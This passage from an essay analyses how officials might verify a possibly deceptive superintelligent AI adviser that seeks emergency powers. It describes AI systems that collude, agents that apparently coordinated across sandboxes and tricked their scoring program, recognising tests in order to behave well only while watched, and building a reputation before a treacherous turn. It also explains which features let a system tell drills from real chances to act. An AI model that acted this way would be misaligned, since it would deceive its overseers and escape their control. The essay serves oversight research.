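The economist Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two experts can sometimes reveal everything they know without a rebuttal, if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose the officials must decide how tightly to control laboratories and how tightly to control ports. One system is biased toward too much control of ports but is unbiased about laboratories, and the reverse is true of the other. The officials can get unbiased advice by asking the first system about laboratories and the second about ports. This fails if both systems are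 biased toward too much control of everything, or if they agree to support each other's demands.

Such deals are easier if the systems can communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of another company. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used such a channel, although they were in separate sandboxes (computing environments meant to isolate them). They also worked together to trick the program that scored them. Officials therefore shouldn't assume that systems are separated just because their operators intended them to be.

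Systems can also collude without exchanging messages. Two copies of the same system, given the same records and seeking the same powers, might each predict which lie the other would tell.

AI systems can answer honestly and still share a hidden aim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that debaters can remain free to choose which truths to present even when the debate reaches the correct verdict. In the protocol they analysed, a debater could slant its reports slightly in each round with little effect on its chance of winning, and the information it conveyed this way could build up over many rounds. In the virus case, two systems could correctly establish that the group exists while choosing facts that make control of the ports look attractive.

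### Superintelligences that check one another

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes letting isolated superintelligences verify one another without human judgment. Each system can submit a proof that it is aligned, meaning roughly that it wants what people want, and can judge the others' proofs without seeing the others' judgments. Systems gain reputation for correct judgments, and a judgment counts as correct if it matches the majority view of the "consistent group", the largest group of systems that regularly agree with one another. A system goes free once it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have accepted its proof.

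Negozio compares this to a professor questioning students who say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each which tyre it was. Students who are telling the truth will agree, while liars have to guess.

But liars who think alike may guess the same answer. Two students who choose among four tyres at random will match 25% of the time. If each has a 70% chance of naming the front right tyre and a 10% chance of naming each of the others, they will match 52% of the time. Asking more questions would expose liars who guess at random, but systems with the same bias could keep giving the same wrong answers. The protocol would then treat their shared error as the truth and reward them for it.

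Negozio assumes that the systems are very different and securely isolated, but leaves open how to achieve either. The protocol also relies on the systems to report hidden messages in one another's submissions, and terminates any system caught sending them. Negozio argues that if no system detects a message, none has received it, but a colluding system could read a message and not report it. All the systems have release as a goal, so they share an incentive to accept one another's proofs.

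The professor's question is still useful for checking a warning. Officials could ask separated systems for details such as the address of the warehouse. If two systems were inventing a plot and each picked one of 10,000 buildings at random, they would pick the same one only once in 10,000 times. A shared address would make random invention unlikely, but both systems could have found the address in the same forged rental contract.

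### A weaker checker or an equal one

The officials may have to choose between a weaker AI system that engineers have tested for years and an untrusted system as capable as the adviser. If the weaker system is as reliable as the panel of scientists in the earlier examples, its endorsement would raise the probability of the virus threat from 47% to 78%.

Suppose the stronger system endorses 95% of true warnings and, when it works honestly and independently, only 5% of false ones. The officials must also allow for some chance that it would back any false warning, because it is colluding with the adviser or has been fooled by the same forgery. If that chance is 30%, its endorsement would raise the probability that the warning is true to only 72%; if it is 10%, to 86%. The two checkers are equally useful when the chance is about 20%. The officials can measure the weaker system's error rates,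 but they have no good way to measure this chance.

Those error rates come from problems with known answers, though, and may not hold for a warning far beyond the weaker system's ability to check. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others against its own answers, it underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. A weak checker might similarly reject a true warning because it couldn't detect the danger itself.

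The officials can use both the stronger and the weaker system by giving them different tasks. The stronger system would look for specific errors in the adviser's case. For example, it might find evidence that the fermenter went to a vaccine company. The weaker system and human investigators would then check each alleged error. Such an objection can be useful even if the stronger system has bad motives, because investigators can check it by contacting the vaccine company, whereas an endorsement would give them nothing to check.

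### When the systems disagree

If the adviser reports a threat and two similar systems say there is none, the warning becomes much less credible. With the figures from the start of this section, including the 10% chance of a joint false alarm, the probability of the threat falls from 47% to about 1% if the systems miss real threats independently. If the other two always miss the same threats as each other, it falls to about 9%, because a single well-hidden plot could explain both answers. These figures assume that the other two systems answer honestly, but a system whose goal was for the attack to succeed would also deny the threat.

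Officials can use a disagreement between the systems to decide what to investigate. If the systems all accept that the group exists but disagree about whether it can release the virus within 72 hours, the officials can ask each system what evidence its answer depends on. If one system has a record that the others lack, the officials can show the others that record and ask again. They should write down the original answers first, because later agreement may only be conformity. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of three copies of one AI model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up right answers 19% of the time and corrected wrong ones 26% of the time.

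Agreement among AI systems gives investigators less to work with than disagreement does. If several systems agree, the claim is unlikely to come from an error that only one of them would make, but they could all be making the same error. Their agreement is also weak evidence for the proposed remedy if they would all gain from it. Investigators still need to check the claim themselves, for example by having police search a warehouse that three systems have all named.

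## Relying on the system's track record

If the police can't search in time, the officials may have to ask how often the adviser has been right. Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence about an expert, because anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happened. But a long run of accurate reports could come from a truthful adviser or from one that is waiting to lie until it has enough to gain.

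### Competence, calibration and honesty

A competent adviser can tell real threats from harmless activity. A calibrated adviser gives probabilities that match how often events happen, so when it gives events a 3% chance, about 3% of them happen. An honest adviser reports what it believes.

An adviser can have some of these qualities without the others. If there is a threat in one week out of 1,000, an adviser that reports a 0.1% chance every week is perfectly calibrated, but it never helps anyone find a threat. A dishonest adviser can be competent and calibrated for years, because it may need to lie only once.

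Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give the usual way to score calibration. For each probability p that the forecaster used:

calibration score = sum of (share of those events that happened − p)² × (share of all forecasts that were p)

A perfect score is 0. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day scores 0. One who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet day scores 0.01, which is worse, although those forecasts are much more useful.

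Checking calibration exposes honest overconfidence. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied pundits' ten-year forecasts from 1985 to 2005. Pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak scenarios that happened 12% of the time, and optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time. If an adviser had the pessimists' record, the officials could treat its "70%" as 12%, at least until it learned that they were doing so.

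### How many clean trials officials need

If the false-alarm rate is p per trial, the chance of no false alarm in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. If none occurs, officials can reject any value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The largest remaining value, about 3/n, is the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate.

| Trials without a false alarm | Upper bound on the false-alarm rate | Time needed at one trial a week |
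|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 6 years |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 57 years |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5,700 years |

In the earlier example, a warning was 47% likely to be true when the false-alarm rate was 1 in 1,000. So 57 years of weekly trials without a false alarm would let the officials conclude only that a warning is at least 47% likely to be true. A single false alarm in n trials raises the upper bound on the false-alarm rate to about 4.7/n, and the officials would then need about 474,000 trials to bring that bound down to 1 in 100,000.

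Showing that the adviser catches threats takes far fewer trials. If it detects all 29 planted threats, the officials can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of such threats. They need both kinds of trial, because an adviser that never reported anything would also have no false alarms. Warnings outside the trials add little to the record if people act on them, because when no catastrophe follows, it is hard to tell whether people prevented one or the warning was false.

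### What makes a trial comparable

The 3/n rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of a false alarm as the emergency does. Suppose the adviser has a clean record in 300,000 trials, but only 30 of them involved a hidden group with a biological weapon. For that kind of case alone, the bound is about 1 in 10. Defining the category more narrowly makes the trials more relevant but leaves fewer of them, and there is no formula for how narrow it should be. The officials also can't reach 300,000 by changing the names in one invented plot, because the adviser would probably repeat any mistake about that plot in every version.

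A trial should reproduce the conditions that could cause a false alarm in the emergency. To test for honest mistakes, it should use similar records, with similar gaps and a similar risk of forgery. It can test for deceit only if the adviser believes that a lie would gain it something and would probably succeed. Even a long record of accurate weather forecasts doesn't show whether an adviser would lie to get control of the ports.

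The trials must also concern the same system. If the developer retrains the adviser, the old record may no longer apply.

### How to pass a calibration test without knowing anything

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can produce calibrated forecasts of it. They treated forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent that chooses the weather.

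A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can't guarantee a good score. Nature could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be badly wrong. The forecaster can escape by choosing partly at random, because Nature must then settle the weather without knowing the forecast. One simple version works like this:

1. The forecaster uses only the values 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and records how often it rained after each.
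2. The forecaster looks for two neighbouring values where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. Suppose it rained on 44% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 46% of the days with a 50% forecast, and there were equally many of each.
3. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%.

If it rains, a forecast of 50% improves the record and a forecast of 40% worsens it. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. The expected effects roughly cancel in either case, so over many days the errors shrink to about the distance between neighbouring values. If the forecaster finds no such pair of neighbouring values, it can use a value that already has an accurate record, since there must be one.

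The result shows that a calibrated record doesn't reveal how much a forecaster knows or whether it is reporting what it knows. A superintelligence would presumably know a great deal about threats, so the main worry is that it might misreport them. A single lie would hardly affect its record. If 900 of 1,000 events that it called 90% likely have happened, one invented threat given the same probability lowers the share from 90% to 89.9%.

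### Stricter tests

A tester could check the forecasts separately for days that follow rain, or for every fifth day. Foster and Vohra report that an ignorant forecaster can still pass in the long run, even if the tester applies every checking rule that a computer could carry out.

In 2003, the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result about tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and would very probably pass someone who gave the true probabilities. For every such test, an ignorant forecaster has a randomised strategy that passes with the same high probability, whatever happens. This is because a forecaster who knew the true probabilities could very probably pass by reporting them, and the minimax theorem from game theory implies that a forecaster who may randomise can do as well without knowing them. The tester can't get around this by choosing secretly from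 a known set of tests, because that choice amounts to another test of the same kind.

*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a test that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass. The forecaster must give a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every event after every possible history, including histories that never occur. A true theory is certain to pass. Any strategy for inventing theories fails on all sequences of events except a set that is small in a technical sense. But the officials have only 72 hours, and tests of this kind can take extremely long to expose an ignorant forecaster. In some of them, a forecaster can pass only after infinitely many events.

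Another approach relies on the limits of the forecaster's computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test in which the events encode a large number followed by its factors. To pass without knowing what will happen, a forecaster must factor large numbers, and there is no known fast method for doing so. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. A superintelligence is likely to be vastly more complicated than any test humans design for it.

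Testers can do better if they already know something about the events. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) considers processes whose long-run patterns a forecaster can learn from data. The forecaster must name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction, and an uninformed forecaster can't pass by faking knowledge. Stewart shows that testing is generally possible if the tester has prior beliefs about the process and accepts a small risk of failing a real expert. These methods might work for rain forecasts, but they may work less well for hidden plots, which are rare and may differ from group to group.

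Officials could use penalties instead of a test. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, study a contract that pays a forecaster to name the least likely outcome and imposes a penalty if that outcome occurs. Suppose there are two outcomes, the payment is 35 and the penalty is 80. A charlatan who thinks both outcomes equally likely expects to lose 5 and refuses. An expert who can run a pilot study that lowers the risk of the penalty from 50% to 37.5% expects to gain 5, minus the cost of the study. An overconfident charlatan would still accept, and the paper proves that no contract can deter every charlatan. The contract would also fail with an adviser that didn't mind the penalty. And because it tests only whether the adviser can find things out, it wouldn't show that the adviser will report them truthfully.

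### Comparing two forecasters

Officials can compare two advisers by the probabilities each gave to what actually happened. Suppose both forecast the same 20 events, one giving each event a 90% chance and the other 50%, and 18 of the events happen. If the officials multiply together the probabilities each adviser gave to the 20 outcomes, the first adviser's product is about 1,570 times the second's.

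Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that a test comparing two experts' forecasts can identify the informed expert within a fixed time, without any prior knowledge of the events. They assume that one of the two knows the true probabilities. An uninformed rival can then avoid detection only by giving forecasts close to those probabilities nearly every time.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a test called cross-calibration, which compares two experts' forecasts of the same events. It groups occasions by what both experts said, such as all the weeks when one gave a 40% chance and the other 30%. The event can't happen in both 40% and 30% of those weeks, so if the experts keep disagreeing, at least one will fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities always passes in the long run, and in that expert's presence an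 ignorant one fails in all but a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. If neither expert knows the true probabilities, at most one usually passes a stricter version of the test, provided they don't coordinate their random choices. If they did coordinate, they could give the same forecasts and pass together.

These tests are imperfect even for comparing experts. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) shows that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test can favour the wrong expert, while a comparison based on cross-calibration may be inconclusive even when events follow a course that one expert had ruled out. The expert who wins a comparison may also still be a poor forecaster. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives an example in which a fair coin toss determines whether it rains. A forecaster who always says 60% should beat one who always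 says 10%, though both are wrong.

Comparison is also slow when the events are rare. If one adviser puts the weekly chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100, 100 weeks without an attack favour the lower figure by a factor of only 2.5. The more basic problem is that all these tests are designed to identify an expert who knows the truth, and a superintelligence that planned to lie later would pass them until it lied.

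### Credibility that an enemy can spend

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a relationship in which one side doesn't know the other's motives. A speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and may eventually benefit from exploiting that reputation. In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) likewise write that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend to get better opportunities later.

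Suppose officials are 95% sure that the adviser is a friend. A friend always tells the truth, and an enemy tells the truth whenever the stakes are low. The adviser then makes 1,000 accurate low-stakes reports. Both a friend and an enemy would certainly have made these reports, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the officials should still be 95% sure.

Credibility can grow, as it does in Sobel's account, only if an enemy might have lied in earlier reports. The table shows how sure the officials should be after 1,000 true reports, assuming they would have caught any lie.

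| Chance that an enemy lies in each low-stakes report | Belief that the adviser is a friend |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.999% |

Whether an enemy will wait to lie depends on what it hopes to gain. Suppose an enemy loses one unit with each true report, because the report helps the officials, and gains one unit from a small lie, which ends its credibility. If it makes 1,000 true reports and then lies to get the ports, it gains the value of the ports minus 1,000 units. That is better than telling a small lie at once if the ports are worth more than 1,001 units. If the enemy loses nothing by making true reports, it will wait for any prize worth more than one unit.

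Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, finds a similar role for patience. In this model, speakers differ in how much they dislike lying, and listeners can't observe this. A speaker gains most from a reputation for being as honest as the most honest speakers, and a more patient speaker minds less how long that reputation takes to build.

In Sobel's model, an enemy loses its credibility once it lies, but a real enemy might not. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to speakers whose information is sometimes wrong. Listeners then can't tell a lie from an honest mistake, so a dishonest insider can manipulate a market repeatedly without being fully found out. If an adviser's record includes a few excusable false alarms, some of them could have been deliberate.

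Even if the officials are 95% sure that the adviser is a friend, its warning isn't necessarily 95% likely to be true. In the virus example, suppose friends and enemies both report 90% of real threats, and honest false alarms are as rare as 1 in 100,000. The probability that the warning is true then depends mainly on how likely an enemy would be to invent a threat this particular week. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the warning is 94% likely to be true. If it is 1 in 100, the warning is 64% likely to be true, and if it is 1 in 10, only 15%. An enemy would be more likely to invent a threat when it had the most to gain, such as the week before the officials planned to replace it. The officials should therefore be more suspicious of a warning that arrives then, however good the adviser's record.

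### The treacherous turn

Bostrom described a more extreme version of this problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI system with goals that conflict with human ones would cooperate while it was weak, because people could still shut it down or change it. Once it was strong enough to succeed, it would stop cooperating without warning. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. Good behaviour under test would not show that the system was safe, because a dangerous system would have a reason to behave just as well.

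Sobel's enemy waits until the stakes are high, while Bostrom's system waits until nobody can stop it. A request for emergency powers could meet both conditions, because the stakes are high and granting it would make the adviser harder to stop.

A system might form harmful goals before it became good at hiding them, in which case people would probably see some failed attempts at deception first. The OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board and tricked their scoring program in 2026 were noticed. This is some reason to expect early warnings from weaker systems, but it is less reassuring about a system that is already superintelligent when it first has a reason to deceive anyone.

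### Do AI systems recognise tests?

A treacherous turn requires a system to recognize when it has a real chance to act, so researchers have studied whether AI models can tell tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, told them apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group and 0.5 for guessing.

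An honest system might recognise every test and tell the truth anyway. But the officials can't assume that a system hasn't noticed a test just because it doesn't mention one. When Anthropic's researchers translated Claude's activations into text, they found signs that it sometimes suspected a test without saying so. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) analyse a spy who leaves secret information unused for a while to seem ignorant, so that the target acts more openly. A system that could recognise tests would gain in the same way by seeming unable to.

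The officials have four main ways to get a more informative record, and recognition weakens some of them much more than others.

### Realistic drills

In a drill, officials create a fake situation in which the adviser could gain power by inventing a threat, and watch whether it does. If the adviser can't tell drills from real opportunities, a dishonest one risks being caught whenever it lies. Suppose the officials run 999 drills for every real opportunity. Lying is then worthwhile for the adviser only if it would gain at least 999 times as much from succeeding as it would lose from being caught.

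This protection shrinks quickly if the adviser learns to spot a sign of reality. Suppose half of all real opportunities show the sign.

| Share of drills that show the same sign | Chance that a situation with the sign is real | Gain needed for a lie to pay, as a multiple of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 999 |
| 1% | 5% | 20 |
| 0.1% | 33% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 83% | 0.2 |

The number of useful trials also falls if the adviser recognizes drills. If it recognizes 99% of 300,000 drills, only 3,000 provide evidence of what it would do when it thought a lie could succeed. The upper bound on its rate of invented threats then rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 without the officials knowing.

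The 2025 and 2026 findings therefore weaken drills more than they weaken any of the alternatives. A superintelligence could compare a fake shipping record with weather reports, fuel prices and the habits of a particular clerk, and the people running the drill would have to make the record consistent with all of them. It may be easier to make real situations look like drills. If all data reached the adviser late, with names replaced and some details altered at random, it would have fewer ways to tell the two apart. But these changes would also make it harder for an honest adviser to detect a real plot.

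### Tests on copies

Because the adviser is a program, officials can test copies of it in ways that nobody could test a person. They could give a copy the records that led to the virus warning, leaving out the fermenter purchase and the payment to the virologist. If the copy still reported the plot with the same confidence, the warning would not depend on the evidence the adviser had cited.

Copies also make large numbers of trials practical. A thousand copies could complete 300,000 trials in the time one system takes to complete 300. The trials must still differ, because copies that read the same file will tend to make the same mistake.

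The system is less likely to recognize a test if the officials replay real data. In the Anthropic study, signs of suspicion were rare in ordinary coding sessions, so a replay of ordinary work might not look like a test to a current model. But a replay works only while the copy does what the original did. If the copy telephones a port or looks up a page that the original never opened, someone has to invent the answer, and a superintelligence could ask questions specifically to find out whether it is being tested.

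### Gradually rising stakes

Officials could instead give the adviser real responsibility in small steps, first over one warehouse, then over one port. Every decision would have real consequences, so the adviser would gain nothing by recognising tests.

Whether an enemy gains by waiting to lie depends on how quickly the stakes rise. Suppose again that a true report sets an enemy back as much as a lie would benefit it, and that both amounts equal the stakes. If the stakes are 10 now and 15 next time, an enemy that waits loses 10 and then gains 15, for a total of 5, so it does better to lie now and gain 10. If the stakes will be 30 next time, waiting yields 20 and is better. In general, an enemy gains by waiting only if the stakes more than double at each step. Officials could therefore raise them by 90% each time, reaching a millionfold increase in about 22 steps, without ever giving such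 an enemy a reason to wait.

This calculation works only if the enemy wants to do harm at every level. An adviser that cares only about controlling all the ports gains nothing by lying about one warehouse, so it will tell the truth at every step except the last.

Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, also find reasons to begin with low stakes, in a model where the hearer is the one who may be biased. If the possible conflict of interest is large, both sides do best when the stakes rise over time, and the larger the conflict, the lower the stakes should start and the faster they should grow. The prospect of bigger decisions later gives a biased party a reason to behave well now. But rising stakes do more to keep communication going than to expose the bias, and the reason to behave well disappears at the final decision, when the stakes are highest.

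An emergency may also leave no time to expand the system's authority gradually. If the adviser has so far managed one port and now asks for control of every port within 72 hours, its record covers only situations where it had much less to gain by misusing its authority.

### Past cases with sealed answers

The officials could also give the adviser old police files on suspected plots and ask which plots were real, withholding the answers they already know. The evidence is authentic, so nobody has to invent a convincing scenario, and each case has a definite outcome.

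The adviser must not have seen the answers in its training data or have any way to look them up, which rules out famous cases. Few secret files are likely to remain, and even if the adviser raised no false alarms in 60 cases of harmless activity, that would only bound its false-alarm rate at 1 in 20. The officials would also have to include cases that investigators dropped, not just those that ended in court, or the adviser would be practising on unusually clear evidence.

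These cases still test competence fairly well if the adviser recognizes them, since even a dishonest adviser usually wants to look capable. But they reveal almost nothing about honesty. The adviser could tell from the dates alone that the plots are over, and lying about a closed case wouldn't persuade anyone to give it control of a port.

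## How much verification is enough to act

None of these checks will make the officials certain, so they have to decide how sure they need to be. That depends on what the adviser asks for. A warning that justifies closing a few laboratories may not justify handing over every port.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C the cost of acting on a false claim, and L the loss that acting averts if the claim is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is therefore better when:

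p > C ÷ (C + L)

For a short laboratory closure, L might be 100 times C, which gives a threshold of 1/101, or about 1%. If the officials were asked to hand over control, and doing so on a false claim would mean losing it permanently, they might consider that as bad as the pandemic. C would then equal L, and the threshold would be 50%. In the earlier example, the adviser's word alone made the threat 47% likely, which is enough to justify the closure but not the handover.

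| Requested action | L compared with C | Threshold | Justified at 47%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close some laboratories for three days | 100 times | 1% | Yes |
| Close every port for three days | 10 times | 9% | Yes |
| Hand over control permanently | Equal | 50% | No |
| The same, if losing control is 10 times worse than the pandemic | One tenth | 91% | No |

Weather forecasters use much the same method, which *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they answer an alarm, so C is $60. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, so L is $600. The boy should raise the alarm whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even if up to 90% of his alarms are then false. Roulston and Smith divide C by L rather than by C + L because the villagers lose the hour whether or not there is a wolf. Dividing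 by C + L gives the same threshold if L counts only the net saving, here $540.

The officials shouldn't read much into the gap between 47% and 50%. If they thought losing control was 20% less bad than the pandemic, the threshold would be 44%, and the same warning would justify the handover. But two other considerations raise the threshold. First, the alternative to a handover is usually a milder measure, not doing nothing. If closing laboratories and ports would stop 60% of attacks, the handover can avert only the remaining 40% of the loss, and the threshold rises to 71%. Second, an adviser might tell the truth about the virus and still refuse to give the ports back. If there is also a 20% chance of that, the threshold rises to 83%.

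### When a test can change the decision

Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, testing first and doing nothing. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one, treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between the two, where the result can change what the doctor does. A National Academies publication gives the example of an exercise test that many doctors would not bother with, because the probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal result and still 76% after a normal one.

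The warehouse search is such a test. In the earlier example, finding nothing lowered the probability from 47% to 4%, which is still above the 1% needed to justify closing the laboratories. The officials should therefore close them without waiting for the search. But the search could settle whether to go ahead with the handover, because finding vials would raise the probability to 99% if the chance of finding planted ones was only 1%.

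### The cost of delay

Suppose that if the threat is real, the release is equally likely at any moment in the 72 hours. A 12-hour test would then come too late in 12/72, or one sixth, of real cases. If the test is perfectly accurate, waiting for it is better than acting at once when:

p × 1/6 × L < (1 − p) × C

This holds for the laboratory closure only if p is below about 6%, but it holds for a handover with C equal to L when p is as high as 86%.

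| Length of test | Real cases in which it is too late | Test before closing laboratories if p is below | Test before a handover if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1 in 12 | 11% | 92% |
| 12 hours | 1 in 6 | 6% | 86% |
| 24 hours | 1 in 3 | 3% | 75% |
| 48 hours | 2 in 3 | 1.5% | 60% |

At 47%, officials without a test should refuse the handover. Even a 60-hour search would therefore be worth running, although it would come too late in five out of six real cases.

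These figures depend on when the release is likely. If the group planned to wait until the 72nd hour and the remedy worked immediately, a 12-hour test would not reduce the chance of stopping the release. If the remedy took 24 hours to work, acting at once could stop only releases in the last 48 hours, and running a 12-hour test first would miss a quarter of those.

The deadline is also part of the adviser's claim. A deceitful adviser could rule out a 12-hour test by saying that the group will strike in ten hours. Some real threats are that urgent, but a liar would choose such a deadline more often than real attackers would. A deadline too short for any test should therefore lower the officials' estimate of the probability that the threat is real.

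Officials can reduce the risk of waiting with interim measures. If the warning is 47% likely to be true, there is a 7.8% chance that the group releases the virus during a 12-hour test. If closing laboratories and guarding ports would prevent 80% of releases, that chance falls to 1.6%. Measures that last only as long as the test avert less harm than measures that last three days. If they still cost as much as the full laboratory closure, they are justified only when the warning is more than 7% likely to be true, instead of 1%, but 47% is well above that threshold.

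An interim measure should leave people in control and expire unless they renew it. Otherwise, it could become the handover it was meant to postpone. Such a measure can also backfire if the group notices the closures and releases the virus early.

### Why the results of several checks don't simply multiply

The likelihood ratios of several checks can be multiplied together only if the checks are independent given whether the claim is true. In that case, three checks that each have a likelihood ratio of 10 multiply the odds by 1,000, which would raise the probability from 47% to 99.9%.

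Suppose customs officers, the police and a second AI system each analyse shipping records that the adviser supplied. Each analysis supports 90% of true warnings and 9% of false ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 10. But for 5% of false warnings, the records are such good forgeries that all three analyses support the warning. When the three results come in, the officials should multiply the odds by a different ratio each time:

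P(this check passes | earlier checks passed, threat real) ÷ P(this check passes | earlier checks passed, no threat)

| Checks passed | Ratio for the latest check | Probability of the threat | Probability if officials wrongly assume independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 93% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 93% | 99.9% |

Passing the first check makes forgery a more likely explanation. By the third check, most of the remaining false warnings rest on forged records, which would pass again, so another pass adds little. However many analyses the officials order, the combined ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, and the probability can't exceed 95%. If the handover required 99%, no amount of work on the adviser's records would be enough.

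A single check that doesn't use those records, such as an interview with the warehouse's landlord, would raise the probability from 93% to 99% if it had the same ratio of 10. Officials can look for shared weaknesses by asking, for each pair of checks, what single failure would let a false claim pass both. For example, forged records could mislead both a panel of scientists and a second AI system. If an outsider forged them, a lie detector could also miss the problem, because the adviser would sincerely believe the records.

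### Pascal's mugging

The threshold C ÷ (C + L) shrinks as L grows. If the adviser says the virus will end humanity and prevent all future generations, L could be so large that the officials would have to obey even if they thought the warning almost certainly false.

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an extreme version, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger. Yudkowsky worries about Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis is less probable the longer its shortest description is. A few extra symbols lengthen the threat's description only slightly but increase the number of victims enormously, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

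*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him the next day. Pascal puts the chance of a tenfold repayment at perhaps 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a 2,000-fold repayment much lower, because he doubts the mugger has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can provide any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal therefore expects to gain nearly 100 happy days and hands it over. Because the reward is finite, he can't reject the offer by objecting to infinite values, as critics of his wager about God do.

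Philosophers and commenters have suggested several ways out. Most are less convincing when the speaker is sometimes right, as the adviser is.

**Capping how much any outcome can count** would protect Bostrom's Pascal, who values happy days without limit, but not necessarily the officials. If they capped L at 1,000 times the harm of a handover (C), the threshold would be 0.1%, and a 47% warning would easily exceed it. It would be better for them to count the same things on both sides. If future generations count towards L, they also count towards C, because they too would live under a system that nobody could remove. This keeps the threshold for a handover high, but it doesn't help with small requests, such as giving up a wallet or closing a laboratory.

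One possible rule is to **ignore tiny probabilities**. Yudkowsky wonders whether people do this. The rule doesn't apply to a 47% warning, and it can fail when there are many small risks. If the adviser issued 10,000 independent warnings, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true, officials with a cutoff of 1 in 5,000 would ignore them all, even though there would be a 63% chance that at least one was true.

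**The possibilities may cancel out.** A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argues that paying the mugger could cause the deaths as easily as prevent them. Another replies that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The possibilities don't cancel for the adviser, even if they do for a stranger who claims magic powers. If the adviser reports 90% of real threats and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, its report is 900 times as likely when the threat is real.

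**One reply is to give larger claims a lower probability.** Pascal does this when he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres. Yudkowsky considers a penalty for hypotheses that require enormous computations, but calls it a hack and asks whether it is true. The officials have a better reason, because larger disasters tend to be rarer, while a liar can invent a larger one with no extra effort. Suppose a threat 1,000 times as bad is also 1,000 times as rare, and the adviser invents such threats as often as smaller ones. After its report, the larger threat would be only 0.09% likely, instead of 47%. The expected loss would be about twice that of the original warning, and further exaggeration would hardly increase it. This reply is the most useful one for the officials, but it depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse, which nobody knows for engineered viruses.

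**Refusing as a matter of policy.** The commenter who rejected the mugger's threat added that otherwise anyone could control him by making up large enough numbers. This is a reason to adopt a rule of refusing, regardless of the arithmetic in any single case. The rule does no harm with a mugger, whose threats are never real, but with the adviser it would mean ignoring some real threats.

### A single decision or a standing rule

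In 100,000 weeks, the adviser would report 90 real threats and raise about 100 false alarms. If the officials closed laboratories every time, they would lose 100 × C to the false alarms. If they ignored every warning they couldn't check, they would lose 90 × L, which is 9,000 × C, so the loss from obeying looks 90 times smaller.

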